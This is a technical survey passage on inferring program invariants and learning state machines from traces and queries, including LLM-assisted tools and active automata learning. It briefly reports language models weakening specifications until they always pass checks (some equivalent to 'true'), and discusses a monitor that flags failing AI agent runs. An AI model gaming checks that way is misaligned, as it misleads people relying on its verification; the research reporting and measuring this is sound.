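| Invariants that relate more than three variables (average of 11 projects) | 5% | 0% |
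| Total time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Total disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |
| Use of the language model | 107 million tokens, about $55 | none |

To measure false positives, one researcher rewrote Daikon's invariants as Java expressions and removed the tools' names. Two others then judged from the source code whether each invariant followed from the program's logic and its programmers' stated intent. They agreed on 89 of the 100, and a third researcher settled the rest. The gap between 18% and 76% is too large to be due to chance, although the sample covered only 19 methods. The blinding can't have been perfect, because any invariant that called a project's own method had to come from Oca. The researchers also didn't measure recall. On the six projects, Daikon reported 498,100 invariants and Oca 20,518, so Daikon may well have found more true ones, even if they were uninteresting.

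The bug experiment used the five latest bugs from each Defects4J project. Each tool inferred invariants from the buggy program, without the tests that reveal the bug. A tool exposed the bug if one of those tests violated an inferred invariant that held throughout the fixed program's test suite. In one case, rounding made a method return about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a sum of squared errors, which can't be negative. This violated an invariant both tools had inferred, that the result is at least zero. Oca's lead comes almost entirely from one project, Collections, where it exposed all five bugs and Daikon exposed one. Of the other 20 bugs, Oca exposed four and Daikon exposed three.

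The share of Oca's invariants that call project-specific methods also varied, from 2% for Hudi, a data platform, to 44% for Dubbo, a framework for communication between services.

The networking library Netty accounts for more than half of Daikon's total time, and Hudi for more than four-fifths of its disk space. Daikon was faster than Oca on four of the 11 projects, including Spring, where Daikon took about two minutes and Oca took 91.

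But these totals leave out Daikon's failed runs. On Netty, Daikon's recorder took 59.8 hours to collect 2.3 terabytes of traces, and Daikon then failed after another 10.5 hours. On Dubbo and the game framework libGDX, the recorder reached the computing cluster's 72-hour limit before finishing. For these three projects, the researchers had to use traces that included the first five visits to each program point and only a sample of later visits. The recorder also exceeded the limit on ten of the 16 Defects4J projects they tried and crashed on another, so only five remained.

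Oca avoids these traces by checking candidates as the program runs, but it must rerun the tests for each new batch of candidates.

All these results are for Java and one small model from 2025, gpt-4.1-mini. A stronger model, which wasn't tested, might propose better candidates.

### Stronger tests for the candidates

Oca relies on whatever tests a project already has. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write both invariants and tests for C++ classes. These tests are sequences of method calls without expected results, since their only purpose is to rule out false candidate invariants. An invariant can be a small program, such as one that compares the heights of the two branches at every node of a balanced tree.

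On nine textbook data structures, 77% of the model's unfiltered invariants passed a separate set of unit tests. After the researchers used the generated tests to filter the invariants, all the remaining ones passed. Passing does not guarantee that an invariant is true, because seven false invariants from Daikon passed the same unit tests. One was that a vector's elements are always in increasing order, which held only because both sets of tests happened to add them that way. Sun and colleagues also reviewed their own tool's passing invariants by hand and judged them all correct.

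They then tried a 1,635-line class from Z3, a widely used automated reasoning tool, and one of Z3's main authors rated the 56 invariants. After removing repeats, 11 were correct and useful, 5 were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless, and 2 were wrong. The useful ones included both invariants that Z3's developers had written, which the researchers had hidden from the model.

Another option is *fuzzing*, which automatically generates many varied inputs. Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026), in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, used fuzzing to test preconditions and postconditions that had already passed the unit tests of two large C++ projects. Fuzzing contradicted 0.4% of them in one project and 8.0% in the other. Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues, in *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, asked a language model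 for tests that would contradict SpecFuzzer's assertions. According to Arvan and colleagues, this removed up to 12% of the invalid assertions.

Feedback from failed checks can also lead a model to propose claims so weak that they always pass. In the second C++ project, about 17% of the accepted specifications from the best-scoring model were equivalent to `true`. In *Guiding Likely Invariant Synthesis on Distributed Systems with Large Language Models* (2025), Xia, Pingle and colleagues saw the same weakening after repeated counterexamples.

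Xia and colleagues got better results by asking the model only to suggest simple conditions, which a conventional learning algorithm then combined to fit the recorded states. With GPT-3.5, this method produced invariants strong enough to imply the required safety property for all eight systems tested, although one invariant was false. The stronger model o3 produced such invariants for only three systems, but it had to write each invariant in one attempt, without feedback from runs.

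### Inferring from code or from behavior

Oca's invariant for `convert` nearly restates the method's second `if` statement. Someone reading the code learns little from it, and the test runs mostly confirm that the `if` statement works as written. It is debatable whether this still counts as inference from behavior.

Test runs can eliminate candidate invariants based on a misreading of the code or on a wrong guess about a method whose code the model wasn't given. But the runs contribute less evidence than they do in Daikon, which might need hundreds of samples before it reports that x is never zero. Oca can accept a candidate after a single evaluation, so in rarely tested code its output depends mostly on the model's interpretation of the source code. Pei and colleagues trained a model to predict Daikon's invariants without running the program. Arvan and colleagues note that this model did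 better than Daikon only when Daikon had five or fewer executions to learn from.

A language model that reads the source code can still propose invariants that don't match what the programmer intended. If the code has a bug, an invariant that accurately describes the code will hold on every test run. If the model instead guesses the intended behavior, a run that triggers the bug will contradict the guess, and Oca will delete it.

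Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured a similar effect for tests rather than invariants. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests that passed on the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, so they would fail once someone fixed it. In one case, the fault inverted a check for a missing component, and the test required the program to raise an error when used normally. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and a normal test generator would have discarded those because they failed on the current code. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, classify tests by the source of their authority. They call tests based on the code's current behavior "implementation-derived", and these can catch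 later changes but not an existing bug.

Names and comments can supply some of the missing intent. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested four models on 24 Java projects in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* They found that the models' assertions mostly captured what the code did rather than what it should do, but that the models did up to 15% better with names chosen by developers than with automatically generated ones. Oca's prompt includes documentation, so its invariants may sometimes reflect intent too. The documentation for the sum of squared errors says that the method returns a "not a number" value when it has too little data. One of Oca's invariants allowed for this case, but the simpler one that both tools found did not.

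Some researchers hide the code from the model. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), the model inferred a specification from only a function's signature and documentation, and an automatic checker then found inputs for which the hidden code violated it. *SpecProbe* (2025) describes a parsing method documented as consuming a quoted string, which implies that the reading position must move forward. One branch of the code left the position unchanged, and a postcondition drawn from the documentation exposed the bug.

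The model may also be wrong. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 sets of incorrect postconditions from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. In 54% of them, the main cause was misuse of the specification language, and in 34% it was a claim that neither the code nor the documentation supported. When a run contradicts a specification inferred from documentation, someone therefore has to work out whether the mistake is in the code, the documentation or the model's interpretation. Oca avoids that work by always treating the code as correct.

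## Learning rules of order and state machines from recorded traces

Learning rules of order, rather than invariants, requires traces that list events and a way to generalize from the recorded sequences to unrecorded ones. Ammons and colleagues did this with state machines in 2002 and encountered most of the problems that later tools also face.

### Cutting traces into scenarios

Whole traces are usually too complicated to learn from. If a program allocates memory for n items and later frees them all, its trace contains n calls to `malloc` followed by n calls to `free`. No finite state machine can describe this pattern for every n, because it would have to count the calls. But each item is involved in only one `malloc` and then one `free`. Ammons and colleagues therefore cut traces into *scenarios*, small groups of calls that concern the same few objects.

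The example is the network server from the first section. The tool links each call that creates or changes a connection to the later calls that use it. It can't identify which arguments matter for this, so an expert has to list them once for each library. The user also picks a *seed*, such as `accept`, the call that takes a new connection. For each `accept` in the trace, the tool collects a limited number of linked calls before and after it into a scenario. A trace of 14 calls with two connections yields two scenarios.

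The tool then makes similar scenarios look alike. It replaces connection numbers such as 8 and 10 with the same standard name, deletes arguments that don't link one call to another, and puts independent calls in a fixed order. Each scenario becomes a short string of letters, one letter per kind of call, and an existing learning algorithm turns the strings into a state machine with a count on every transition.

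Every run may have to cross a transition even if its count is low. For example, the transitions in a machine's loop may have counts of 10,000, while those from the start state and into the final state have counts of 5. To find the rare transitions, the tool therefore computes the probability that a run crosses each one, and removes those whose probability is below a cutoff.

Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix. They looked for a rule about copying and pasting that the X11 manual states in English: a program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the miner on all the programs together, it failed to find the rule because several programs broke it.

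They then added one program at a time. An expert approved a machine learned from the first program, and the tool checked each new trace against the current machine. Of the 15 further programs, four passed. Six failed because the machine was still too narrow, so the expert added their traces and the miner learned a more general machine. The other five broke the rule. Two of these had real bugs, and three used the selection mechanism for private communication, which the manual did not account for. The final machine had six states and nine transitions, and it closely matched the English rule.

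This is a good result for a first attempt, but it relied heavily on the expert, who decided which parts of the machine to keep because there were too few traces to remove rare transitions automatically. When the researchers later ran the automatic step for comparison, its result differed from the expert's on five of 27 states.

### Rules about two events

A cheaper approach is to learn many small rules instead of one machine. The following three traces of a file object will serve as an example here and in the next part:

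```
open  read  close
open  read  read  close
open  close
```

Researchers often write rules of order in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences. G means "at every point in the trace", X "at the next event", F "at some point from here on", and ¬ "not". The formula ¬a W b means that a does not occur before the first b. Le, Le and colleagues, in *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions*, use templates that include these three:

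| Template | Formula | Example that fits all three traces |
|---|---|---|
| a is always followed by b | G(a → XF b) | `open` is always followed by `close` |
| a is never followed by b | G(a → XG ¬b) | `close` is never followed by `read` |
| a is always preceded by b | ¬a W b | `read` is always preceded by `open` |

Three more templates add the word "immediately". A miner fills each template with every pair of events and tests the resulting rules, much as Daikon does with values. The third trace contradicts the rule "`open` is always immediately followed by `read`".

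In *Perracotta*, Yang, Evans and colleagues concentrated on a single strict template in which two events alternate (P, S, P, S and so on), such as acquiring and releasing a lock. Their tool keeps a small state machine for each ordered pair of events and, at each step of the trace, updates only the machines for pairs that involve the current event. Its running time is proportional to n × L for n different events and a trace of length L, so it could process a trace of 10 million events in 10 hours.

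Traces from large systems almost always contain some violations, so Perracotta does not require a rule to hold everywhere. It cuts the trace into pieces, each with one or more Ps followed by one or more Ss, and scores the rule by the share of pieces that are exactly PS. If a program acquires (P) and releases (S) a lock 19 times, then acquires it three times without releasing it, 19 of the 20 pieces fit and the score is 0.95.

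A rule can also appear broken because the trace lacks detail. If a program acquires lock 1, acquires lock 2, releases lock 2 and releases lock 1, a trace without the locks' identities shows two acquisitions and then two releases. If the trace includes the identities, splitting it by lock shows that acquisitions and releases alternate for each lock.

Yang and colleagues recorded 5.8 million events in the Windows kernel and its core components. With a minimum score of 0.90, Perracotta found 7,611 rules, far too many to read. The researchers dropped pairs in which the first function calls the second, directly or through others, because that order is obvious from the code. They also kept only pairs with similar names, such as `ExAcquireFastMutexUnsafe` and `ExReleaseFastMutexUnsafe`. This left 142 rules, of which they judged 56 useful. Checking ten rules with a verification tool led them to a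 previously unknown deadlock bug in the Windows Vista file system. The name filter was more powerful than the call filter, but it removes any rule whose two functions have unrelated names, even if the rule is important.

Perracotta can join rules into chains. If A alternates with B, B with C, and A with C, then the three events repeat in the order A, B, C. The longest chain for JBoss, a Java application server, nearly matched a diagram in the official specification for transactions. It lacked one link, between adding a resource to a transaction and removing it, because a program may commit the resource instead, and alternating pairs can't express a choice between two events.

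For other patterns, users can write their own templates. In *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh describe Texada, a tool that accepts any formula in linear temporal logic and tries every combination of events in it. Texada also reports a rule's *support*, roughly the number of places where the trace could have broken the rule but didn't. Support matters because a rule can rest on little evidence. In slides for *General LTL Specification Mining*, Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh show Texada inferring from four login traces that a guest login is always followed by authorization, though only two of the traces contain a guest login.

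One of Texada's demonstrations uses an array-based stack that comes with Daikon and has the same methods as the StackAr class from the first section. In that section, a trace of seven calls suggested that no `topAndPop` comes before the first `push`. In Texada's 87 traces of the stack, no `push` comes before the first `topAndPop`. Both rules fit their traces, but a stack requires neither. Lemieux and Beschastnikh suspected that the class guards against popping an empty stack, and found support for this in another mined rule, that `topAndPop` is always immediately followed by `isEmpty`.

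### Merging states

Rules about pairs leave a reader to work out how they fit together, whereas a state machine shows this directly. Most miners of state machines start from a *prefix tree*, which has one state for each different beginning of a trace. The three file traces give this tree:

```
0 -- open --> 1
1 -- read --> 2        1 -- close --> 4
2 -- read --> 3        2 -- close --> 5
3 -- close --> 6
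```

The tree accepts the three recorded traces and nothing else. To generalize, a miner merges states that seem to represent the same situation. The classic algorithm, *k-tails*, which Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published in 1972, merges two states if the same sequences of up to k events can follow them. Here are those sequences for k = 1, and the ones of length two that k = 2 adds, with "end" marking the end of a trace:

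| State | Events so far | What can follow, k = 1 | Added by k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | open | open read, open close |
| 1 | open | read, close | read read, read close, close end |
| 2 | open read | read, close | read close, close end |
| 3 | open read read | close | close end |
| 4, 5, 6 | anything up to close | end | none |

With k = 1, states 1 and 2 match, and so do states 4, 5 and 6. The transition from 1 to 2 now starts and finishes in the same state, so it becomes a loop:

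```
start      -- open  --> open
open       -- read  --> open
open       -- read  --> last read
open       -- close --> closed
last read  -- close --> closed
```

This machine accepts `open`, then any number of `read` events, then `close`, although no trace had more than two reads. It rejects a read before `open`, a read after `close` and a second `close`. It also rejects reopening a closed file, which may be legal, because no trace included it. The "last read" state is redundant, and a miner that allows only one transition per event would merge it into "open".

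With k = 2, states 1 and 2 no longer match, because two more reads can follow state 1 but only one can follow state 2. Only the closed states merge, and the machine accepts exactly the three original traces. Adding a trace with three reads would make states 1 and 2 match again and bring back the loop. With k = 0, all states match, and the machine accepts any sequence.

With a larger k, the miner merges fewer states and needs more traces. But a small k can merge states that should be separate. Suppose a login system locks an account after three wrong passwords, and the traces show users succeeding after zero, one or two failures, and one account being locked after a third failure. After zero, one or two failures, the next event is either a success or another failure, so with k = 1 the miner merges these three states. The resulting machine lets a user fail ten times and then log in.

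In *GK-tail+*, Mariani, Pezzè and Santoro measured how k affects the machines inferred for five Java classes, and settled on k = 2. As k rose from 1 to 4, the average machine grew from 61 states to 360, and the average running time rose from about six minutes to more than twelve hours. Accuracy, averaged over accepting legal traces and rejecting illegal ones, rose only from 53% to 62%.

### Choosing merges by evidence, and adding conditions on data

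k-tails merges any two states that match, without asking how much data supports the match. *Evidence-driven* merging scores the possible merges and makes the best one first. Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2017), in *flexfringe*, describe a version that starts with the root of the prefix tree as its only settled state. It compares each settled state with each state one step beyond. For every such pair, it checks whether a merge would conflict with the data and scores the evidence for it. It then makes the merge with the highest score, along with any further merges needed so that no state has two transitions for the same event. If no score is high enough, one of the outer states becomes settled too, and the search continues from there.

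The original check for conflicts depends on traces labelled as accepted or rejected. It blocks any merge that would combine a state where an accepted trace ends with one where a rejected trace ends. Without rejected traces, the algorithm can merge the whole file-object tree into one state that accepts everything. A single rejected trace, such as `open close read`, would rule that machine out. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report this collapse in *Automata from Agent Traces*, where they ran the algorithm on accepted traces alone.

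Other versions use frequencies instead of labels. Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, merges two states if the proportions of events that follow them differ by no more than sampling chance could explain. Flexfringe can run it too, and lets users overrule merges that make no sense for the system being studied.

Whether a call is legal may depend on its arguments. GK-tail+ learns a state machine in which each transition has a *guard*, a condition on those arguments. It first combines traces with the same sequence of events, keeping all their argument values. It then merges states by their sequences of events. Finally, it runs Daikon on the values collected at each transition to infer the guard. From calls to `setAge` with 15, 51 and 28, for example, it might infer `age > 0`. An earlier version ran Daikon before merging, once for every event in the combined traces. Running Daikon after merging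 instead cut the total time by more than half.

GK-tail+ can also merge states more freely than k-tails. It can merge two states when the sequences that can follow one include all those that can follow the other. In the file example, this restores the loop even with k = 2, because every sequence that can follow state 2 can also follow state 1. This assumes that state 2 looks different only because the tests explored it less.

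Mariani and colleagues tested the tool on 18 Java classes by learning a machine from nine-tenths of the traces and checking whether it accepted the rest. For three classes with 20 traces or fewer, it accepted none of the held-out traces. More traces generally helped, but results differed widely even between two classes with 220 traces each. The machine accepted 98% of the held-out traces for the class whose traces contained 21 different events, and 38% for the class with 138. The guards had a smaller effect, causing the machine to reject only a few percent of legal traces for most classes.

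### What accepted traces cannot settle

Gold's 1967 theorem, mentioned in the first section, assumes conditions that favor the learner. The learner sees an endless list of correct traces, in which every correct trace eventually appears. After each trace, it proposes a machine. It succeeds if it eventually proposes a correct machine and never changes it.

Suppose a learner could do this for every finite state machine. If it sees only `open close`, it must eventually propose a machine that allows no reads, since that could be the whole truth. If we then add traces with one read, it must eventually propose "at most one", and the same happens with two reads, three reads, and so on. Over time the traces include every number of reads, so the right answer is "any number", but the learner keeps changing its proposal forever. A learner that proposes "any number" early avoids this problem, but it is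 wrong whenever there is a limit.

The theorem applies to learners that must be able to learn every finite state machine, but a learner that considers only a narrow family of machines can succeed. For instance, if the most recent event alone determines the state, a fixed set of events allows only finitely many machines, and enough traces will identify the right one. But if the real rule lies outside the family, as the limit on wrong passwords does here, the learner settles on a wrong machine. Every miner in this section makes some assumption of this kind about the real rule, whether through its templates, its choice of k or its cutoff for rare behavior.

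Labelled traces help because a learner can look for the smallest machine that accepts all the accepted traces and rejects all the rejected ones. Gold proved in 1978 that finding this machine is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. State-merging tools therefore usually make the best merge available at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest machine. Yang and colleagues mined rules about pairs of events instead, for the same reason.

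In practice, learners have hardly any rejected traces to work with. Recorded programs have usually passed some tests, and they mostly avoid forbidden sequences. If a program breaks a rule, its trace may look like any other unless the mistake causes an error that the recorder captures. A sequence that never appears may be forbidden or just untried. A learner could distinguish these cases by running the system on the sequence, but not from a fixed set of recordings.

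To test whether a machine rejects illegal traces, researchers therefore have to invent some. Mariani and colleagues did this by randomly swapping or deleting events in legal traces. For the ten classes with the highest share of accepted legal traces, the machines learned by exact matching rejected about 97% of traces with two neighboring events swapped, but only about 65% of those with two distant events swapped. It is hard to know how bad the second figure is because some of the altered traces were probably legal. Swapping two unrelated lookups does no harm, and the researchers discarded only altered traces that matched a recorded one.

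Even experts can find it hard to say which sequences of calls are forbidden. For Java's `StringTokenizer`, which splits a text into pieces, Le and colleagues count a trace with two `nextToken` calls in a row as incorrect, because the second call may fail if no pieces are left. But they accept a trace that calls `nextToken` right after creating the object, and that call also fails if the text is empty. Whether a miner is wrong to allow both traces depends on whether the rule is "never risk an error" or "follow the usual pattern".

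### State machines learned from AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. Each run leaves a trace. In August 2026, Cho and colleagues learned state machines from such traces. They first reduced every message to an activity, usually the name of the tool or the kind of message. Each of their twelve datasets had between 6 and 42 different activities.

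They then built a prefix tree and merged all states reached by the same activity, whereas k-tails merges states according to what can come next. The resulting machine has one state per activity plus a start state, so it records only which activities directly followed which. For the file object, it would again allow any number of reads. A final step removes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. This makes little difference with thousands of runs, but with the three file traces it would delete both the repeated read and the direct step from `open` to `close`, leaving only `open read close`.

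This simplicity gives each state plenty of data. On runs of an airline customer-service agent, the method produced 18 states, and the machine could follow every step of the runs held back for testing. The k-tails algorithm needed 38 states with k = 1. With k = 2 it needed 732, and its machine could follow only 77% of the steps. Following a run is a weak test, however, because a one-state machine that accepts everything would pass it. Stronger evidence is that the method's machines rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. They detected small changes less reliably, rejecting 61% to 98% of runs with one step deleted, depending on the dataset.

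The researchers then trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes to predict which runs had failed. For each run, it used how often the run visited each state, how long its messages were in that state, how many errors occurred, and how improbable its transitions were. Whether the machine could follow a run did not help predict failure, because failing runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. The table shows the classifier's results on new runs from eight datasets of real agent behavior. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the classifier rates a random failing run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

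| Dataset | Type of task | Runs | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Varied, labelled safe or unsafe | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Programming | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
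| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |

On a ninth dataset, of synthetic programming runs, the score was 0.703.

These scores are well above chance, but much of the information comes from the traces rather than from the machine. On SWE-agent, simple statistics such as the length of a run and how many times each activity occurred scored 0.720, compared with 0.799 for the measurements based on the machine. With a fuller set of statistics and the same type of classifier for both, the statistics scored 0.793 and the machine-based measurements 0.813.

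Cho and colleagues also suggest that an agent's tools and task shape its behavior more than the language model does. Their evidence is that one machine, built for each customer-service dataset from the runs of four language models, could follow all four. This is nearly guaranteed, because a machine learned from a set of runs can follow almost everything in them. A better test is to learn a machine from one model's runs and try it on another's. On average, those machines could follow between 96% and 99% of the steps, so the models do seem to use the tools in much the same order. The classifier was worse at predicting failure when it learned from another model's runs (an average score of 0.786) than when it learned from the same model's runs (0.877).

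On SWE-agent, successful runs used nine of the 25 states, while failing runs used all 25. The researchers describe the successful runs as focused and the failing ones as chaotic exploration, but 84% of the runs failed, so rare activities had about five times as many chances to appear in a failing run as in a successful one.

The same imbalance affects their test of a monitor that stops runs early. The monitor looks for agents that keep cycling through the same few states, and on average it flagged them about a third of the way through a run. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.914. AUROC, which can't be raised by flagging every run, was 0.66 for predictions from the first quarter of a run.

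## Learning state machines by querying a running system

*Active automata learning* algorithms choose input sequences and run the system on them, instead of relying on recorded traces. Most of them descend from L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

In Angluin's framework, a learner questions a teacher who knows the correct state machine. The learner starts out knowing only which inputs exist. In a *membership query*, it runs the system on a chosen input sequence to see the response. In an *equivalence query*, it asks whether a proposed state machine matches the system. If not, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the two differ.

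### The observation table

In this example, the file object from the previous section can also return an error. Its three traces contained only successful calls. The file starts closed. `open` works only on a closed file, and `read` and `close` work only on an open one. A closed file can be reopened, which none of the traces showed. After one call fails, every later call fails. A membership query succeeds if every call in its sequence succeeds.

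L* keeps the results in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a sequence of calls, each column for a continuation, and each cell records whether the sequence followed by the continuation succeeds. If two rows have the same entries, their sequences may have left the system in the same state. The k-tails algorithm also compares what can follow each state, but only L* can run a continuation to get a missing result.

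The upper part of the table holds sequences that may represent states, and the lower part holds those sequences extended by one call. The table is *closed* if every lower row equals some upper row, so that every transition leads to a state. It is *consistent* if any two equal upper rows stay equal after the same call is added to both, so that each transition leads to only one state. When the table has both properties, L* builds a machine with one state for each distinct upper row.

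The run below follows the steps in *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017). At first the upper part contains only the empty sequence, and the only continuation is "nothing more". The empty sequence counts as a success. Of the three possible first calls, `open` succeeds, while `read` and `close` fail. No upper row contains a failure, so the table isn't closed, and L* moves `read` to the upper part. It then tries each call after `read`, and all three fail. The table is now closed and consistent, and it gives this machine:

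```
working -- open        --> working
working -- read, close --> error
error   -- any call    --> error
```

According to this machine, a program can open the file any number of times but never read it. The teacher might reply to the first equivalence query with `open read`, which succeeds on the real object. L* adds the counterexample and all its beginnings to the upper part, then runs their extensions. The empty sequence and `open` now have equal rows, because both succeed. But if `read` is added to both, the first fails and the second succeeds, so the table is inconsistent. L* repairs it by adding a column for `read`:

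| Part | Sequence | Nothing more | Then `read` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | succeeds | fails |
| Upper | `read` | fails | fails |
| Upper | `open` | succeeds | succeeds |
| Upper | `open read` | succeeds | succeeds |
| Lower | `close` | fails | fails |
| Lower | `read`, then any call | fails | fails |
| Lower | `open open` | fails | fails |
| Lower | `open close` | succeeds | fails |
| Lower | `open read open` | fails | fails |
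| Lower | `open read read` | succeeds | succeeds |
| Lower | `open read close` | succeeds | fails |

To fill in the row for `open close`, L* runs `open close read`, which fails. The k-tails machine also rejected this sequence, but only because no trace contained it.

The table is closed and consistent again. Its upper part has three different rows, which give three states:

```
closed -- open        --> open
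closed -- read, close --> error
open   -- read        --> open
open   -- close       --> closed
open   -- open        --> error
error  -- any call    --> error
```

This machine matches the real object, so the teacher accepts it. L* needed two equivalence queries and 22 membership queries, counting the empty sequence.

The machine correctly allows a program to reopen a closed file, although L* never ran `open close open`. L* inferred this from the equal rows for `open close` and the empty sequence. If the object had forbidden reopening, all 22 answers would have been the same, and only the second equivalence query could have revealed the mistake.

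### Why the number of queries stays small

Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, gives a short proof that L* needs few queries. Two sequences with different rows must lead to different states, because one state can't both succeed and fail on the same continuation. The number of different rows therefore never exceeds n, the number of states in the smallest correct machine. Every counterexample leads to at least one more state, so the learner makes at most n equivalence queries. With a different inputs and a longest counterexample of m calls, the number of membership queries is at most

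n²(1 + a) + n log₂ m.

For the file object, that is 39. The first term counts the cells of the table. The second counts the queries needed to analyze counterexamples, using a refinement by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire. The original L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to the table, which requires many queries if the counterexample has a thousand calls. Rivest and Schapire instead look for the one step where the proposed machine goes wrong.

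Their method replaces the first i calls of the counterexample with a known sequence that leads to the same state of the proposed machine, then runs the remaining calls on the real system. With i = 0, the counterexample is unchanged and the system gives its true answer. With i = m, where m is the total number of calls, the system gives the answer that the machine wrongly predicted. The answer must therefore change at some i in between, and a binary search finds such a point in about ten queries for a counterexample of a thousand calls. There, the learner has two sequences that lead to the same state of the proposed machine but to different states of the real system.

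L#, a newer algorithm, replaces the table with a tree much like the prefix tree of the previous section. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* that L* runs redundant queries because it fills in every cell of its table. L# learns *Mealy machines*, in which every transition has an output as well as an input, so each run gives a response to every call rather than a single success or failure.

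Two points in the tree are *apart* if the same calls produced different responses from each. L# keeps a group of points that are all apart from one another, so they must be different states. It examines the points one call beyond this group. If one of these outer points is apart from every member, it is a new state and joins the group. If it could still match two members, L# runs a sequence that separates those two, and the response rules out at least one. Once each outer point has a single match, L# proposes a machine.

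In the worst case, L# needs about as many queries as the best earlier algorithms. On models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, it needed between one and four queries for each combination of state and input. A variant that chooses each call based on the previous response was among the fastest algorithms on every model. But this advantage nearly disappeared when Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the tests used in place of equivalence queries, because those tests made up most of the total.

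### Replacing the teacher with random tests

Real systems don't answer equivalence queries, and anyone who knew the correct machine for a server wouldn't need to learn it. The polynomial bound doesn't show how much the teacher contributes. For example, if a lock opens only for one secret sequence of 20 binary digits and a learner first proposes that nothing opens it, a perfect teacher would have to reply with the secret sequence. Without that reply, the learner might have to try more than a million sequences.

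*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) replaced the teacher with random tests. The learner draws input sequences from a probability distribution, runs them on the system, and compares the responses with the predictions of its hypothesized machine. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesized machine.

The number of tests depends on how much error is tolerable. Suppose the proposed machine is wrong on at least a share ε of the sequences drawn. One test misses the error with probability at most 1 − ε, and q independent tests all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than exp(−εq). A learner may propose many machines, and each is another opportunity to accept a bad one. If δ is the total chance of failure that the user will tolerate, Angluin allots δ/2 to the first proposal, δ/4 to the second, and so on, so the sum stays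 below δ. Setting exp(−εq) equal to δ/2^i gives the number of tests for the i-th proposal:

q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 tests, the second 439 and the tenth 993. These numbers don't depend on the size of the system.

In return, the user can be 95% confident that the accepted machine is wrong on less than 1% of sequences drawn from the same distribution. This guarantee is weak if the distribution seldom produces the sequences that matter. Suppose the file object forbids reopening, and the learner tests the three-state machine above on random sequences of ten calls. Most such sequences fail early, whether or not reopening is possible. The machine and the object disagree about only 87 of the 59,049 possible sequences, or 0.15%, so 439 tests would miss the mistake about half the time, and the guarantee would still hold. Comparing the response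 to every call, as learners of Mealy machines do, raises the share of sequences that reveal the mistake to 5.6%, so 439 tests would almost certainly find it, but this kind of change does not help with the lock.

### The W-method

The *W-method*, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed independently in the 1970s, chooses tests systematically. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe each test as three sequences joined together:

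1. a sequence that reaches some state of the proposed machine,
2. any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs,
3. a sequence that helps identify the state reached, by distinguishing it from others.

The user chooses k. The resulting tests are *k-complete*, which means that if the system has at most k more states than the proposed machine and passes every test, the two are guaranteed to be equivalent on input sequences of any length.

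For the three-state file machine, the empty sequence, `open` and `read` reach the three states. Two endings, the empty sequence and `read`, distinguish them. With k = 0 there are four possible middles, the empty one and the three single calls, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 tests, including some duplicates. None of them reopens the file. An object that forbids reopening has four states, because a file that was never opened differs from one that was closed. The guarantee for k = 0 therefore doesn't cover it. With k = 1 there are 78 tests, including `open close open`.

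The number of tests grows exponentially with k, since each extra step multiplies the number of possible middle sections by the number of inputs. The models that Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) studied in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* have up to 200 inputs. With 200 inputs, there are 40,000 possible sequences of two inputs to try from each state and 8 million of three, so they could not go beyond two.

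The guarantee also depends on an assumed limit on the number of states in the system. Tests can't confirm this limit, because no finite set of tests can rule out a system that behaves differently only after more calls than the longest test contains, and the owner of an undocumented system rarely knows how many states it has. Many learners therefore go to a state of the proposed machine, take a random walk from there, and then check which state they have reached. This tends to find counterexamples quickly but doesn't guarantee equivalence.

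If the source code is available, a verification tool can do part of the teacher's job. In *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, Jeppu, Melham and Kroening derive conditions that would hold if the proposed machine included all of the system's behavior, then check them against the code. Each condition that fails produces a new trace to learn from.

### Connecting a learner to a real system

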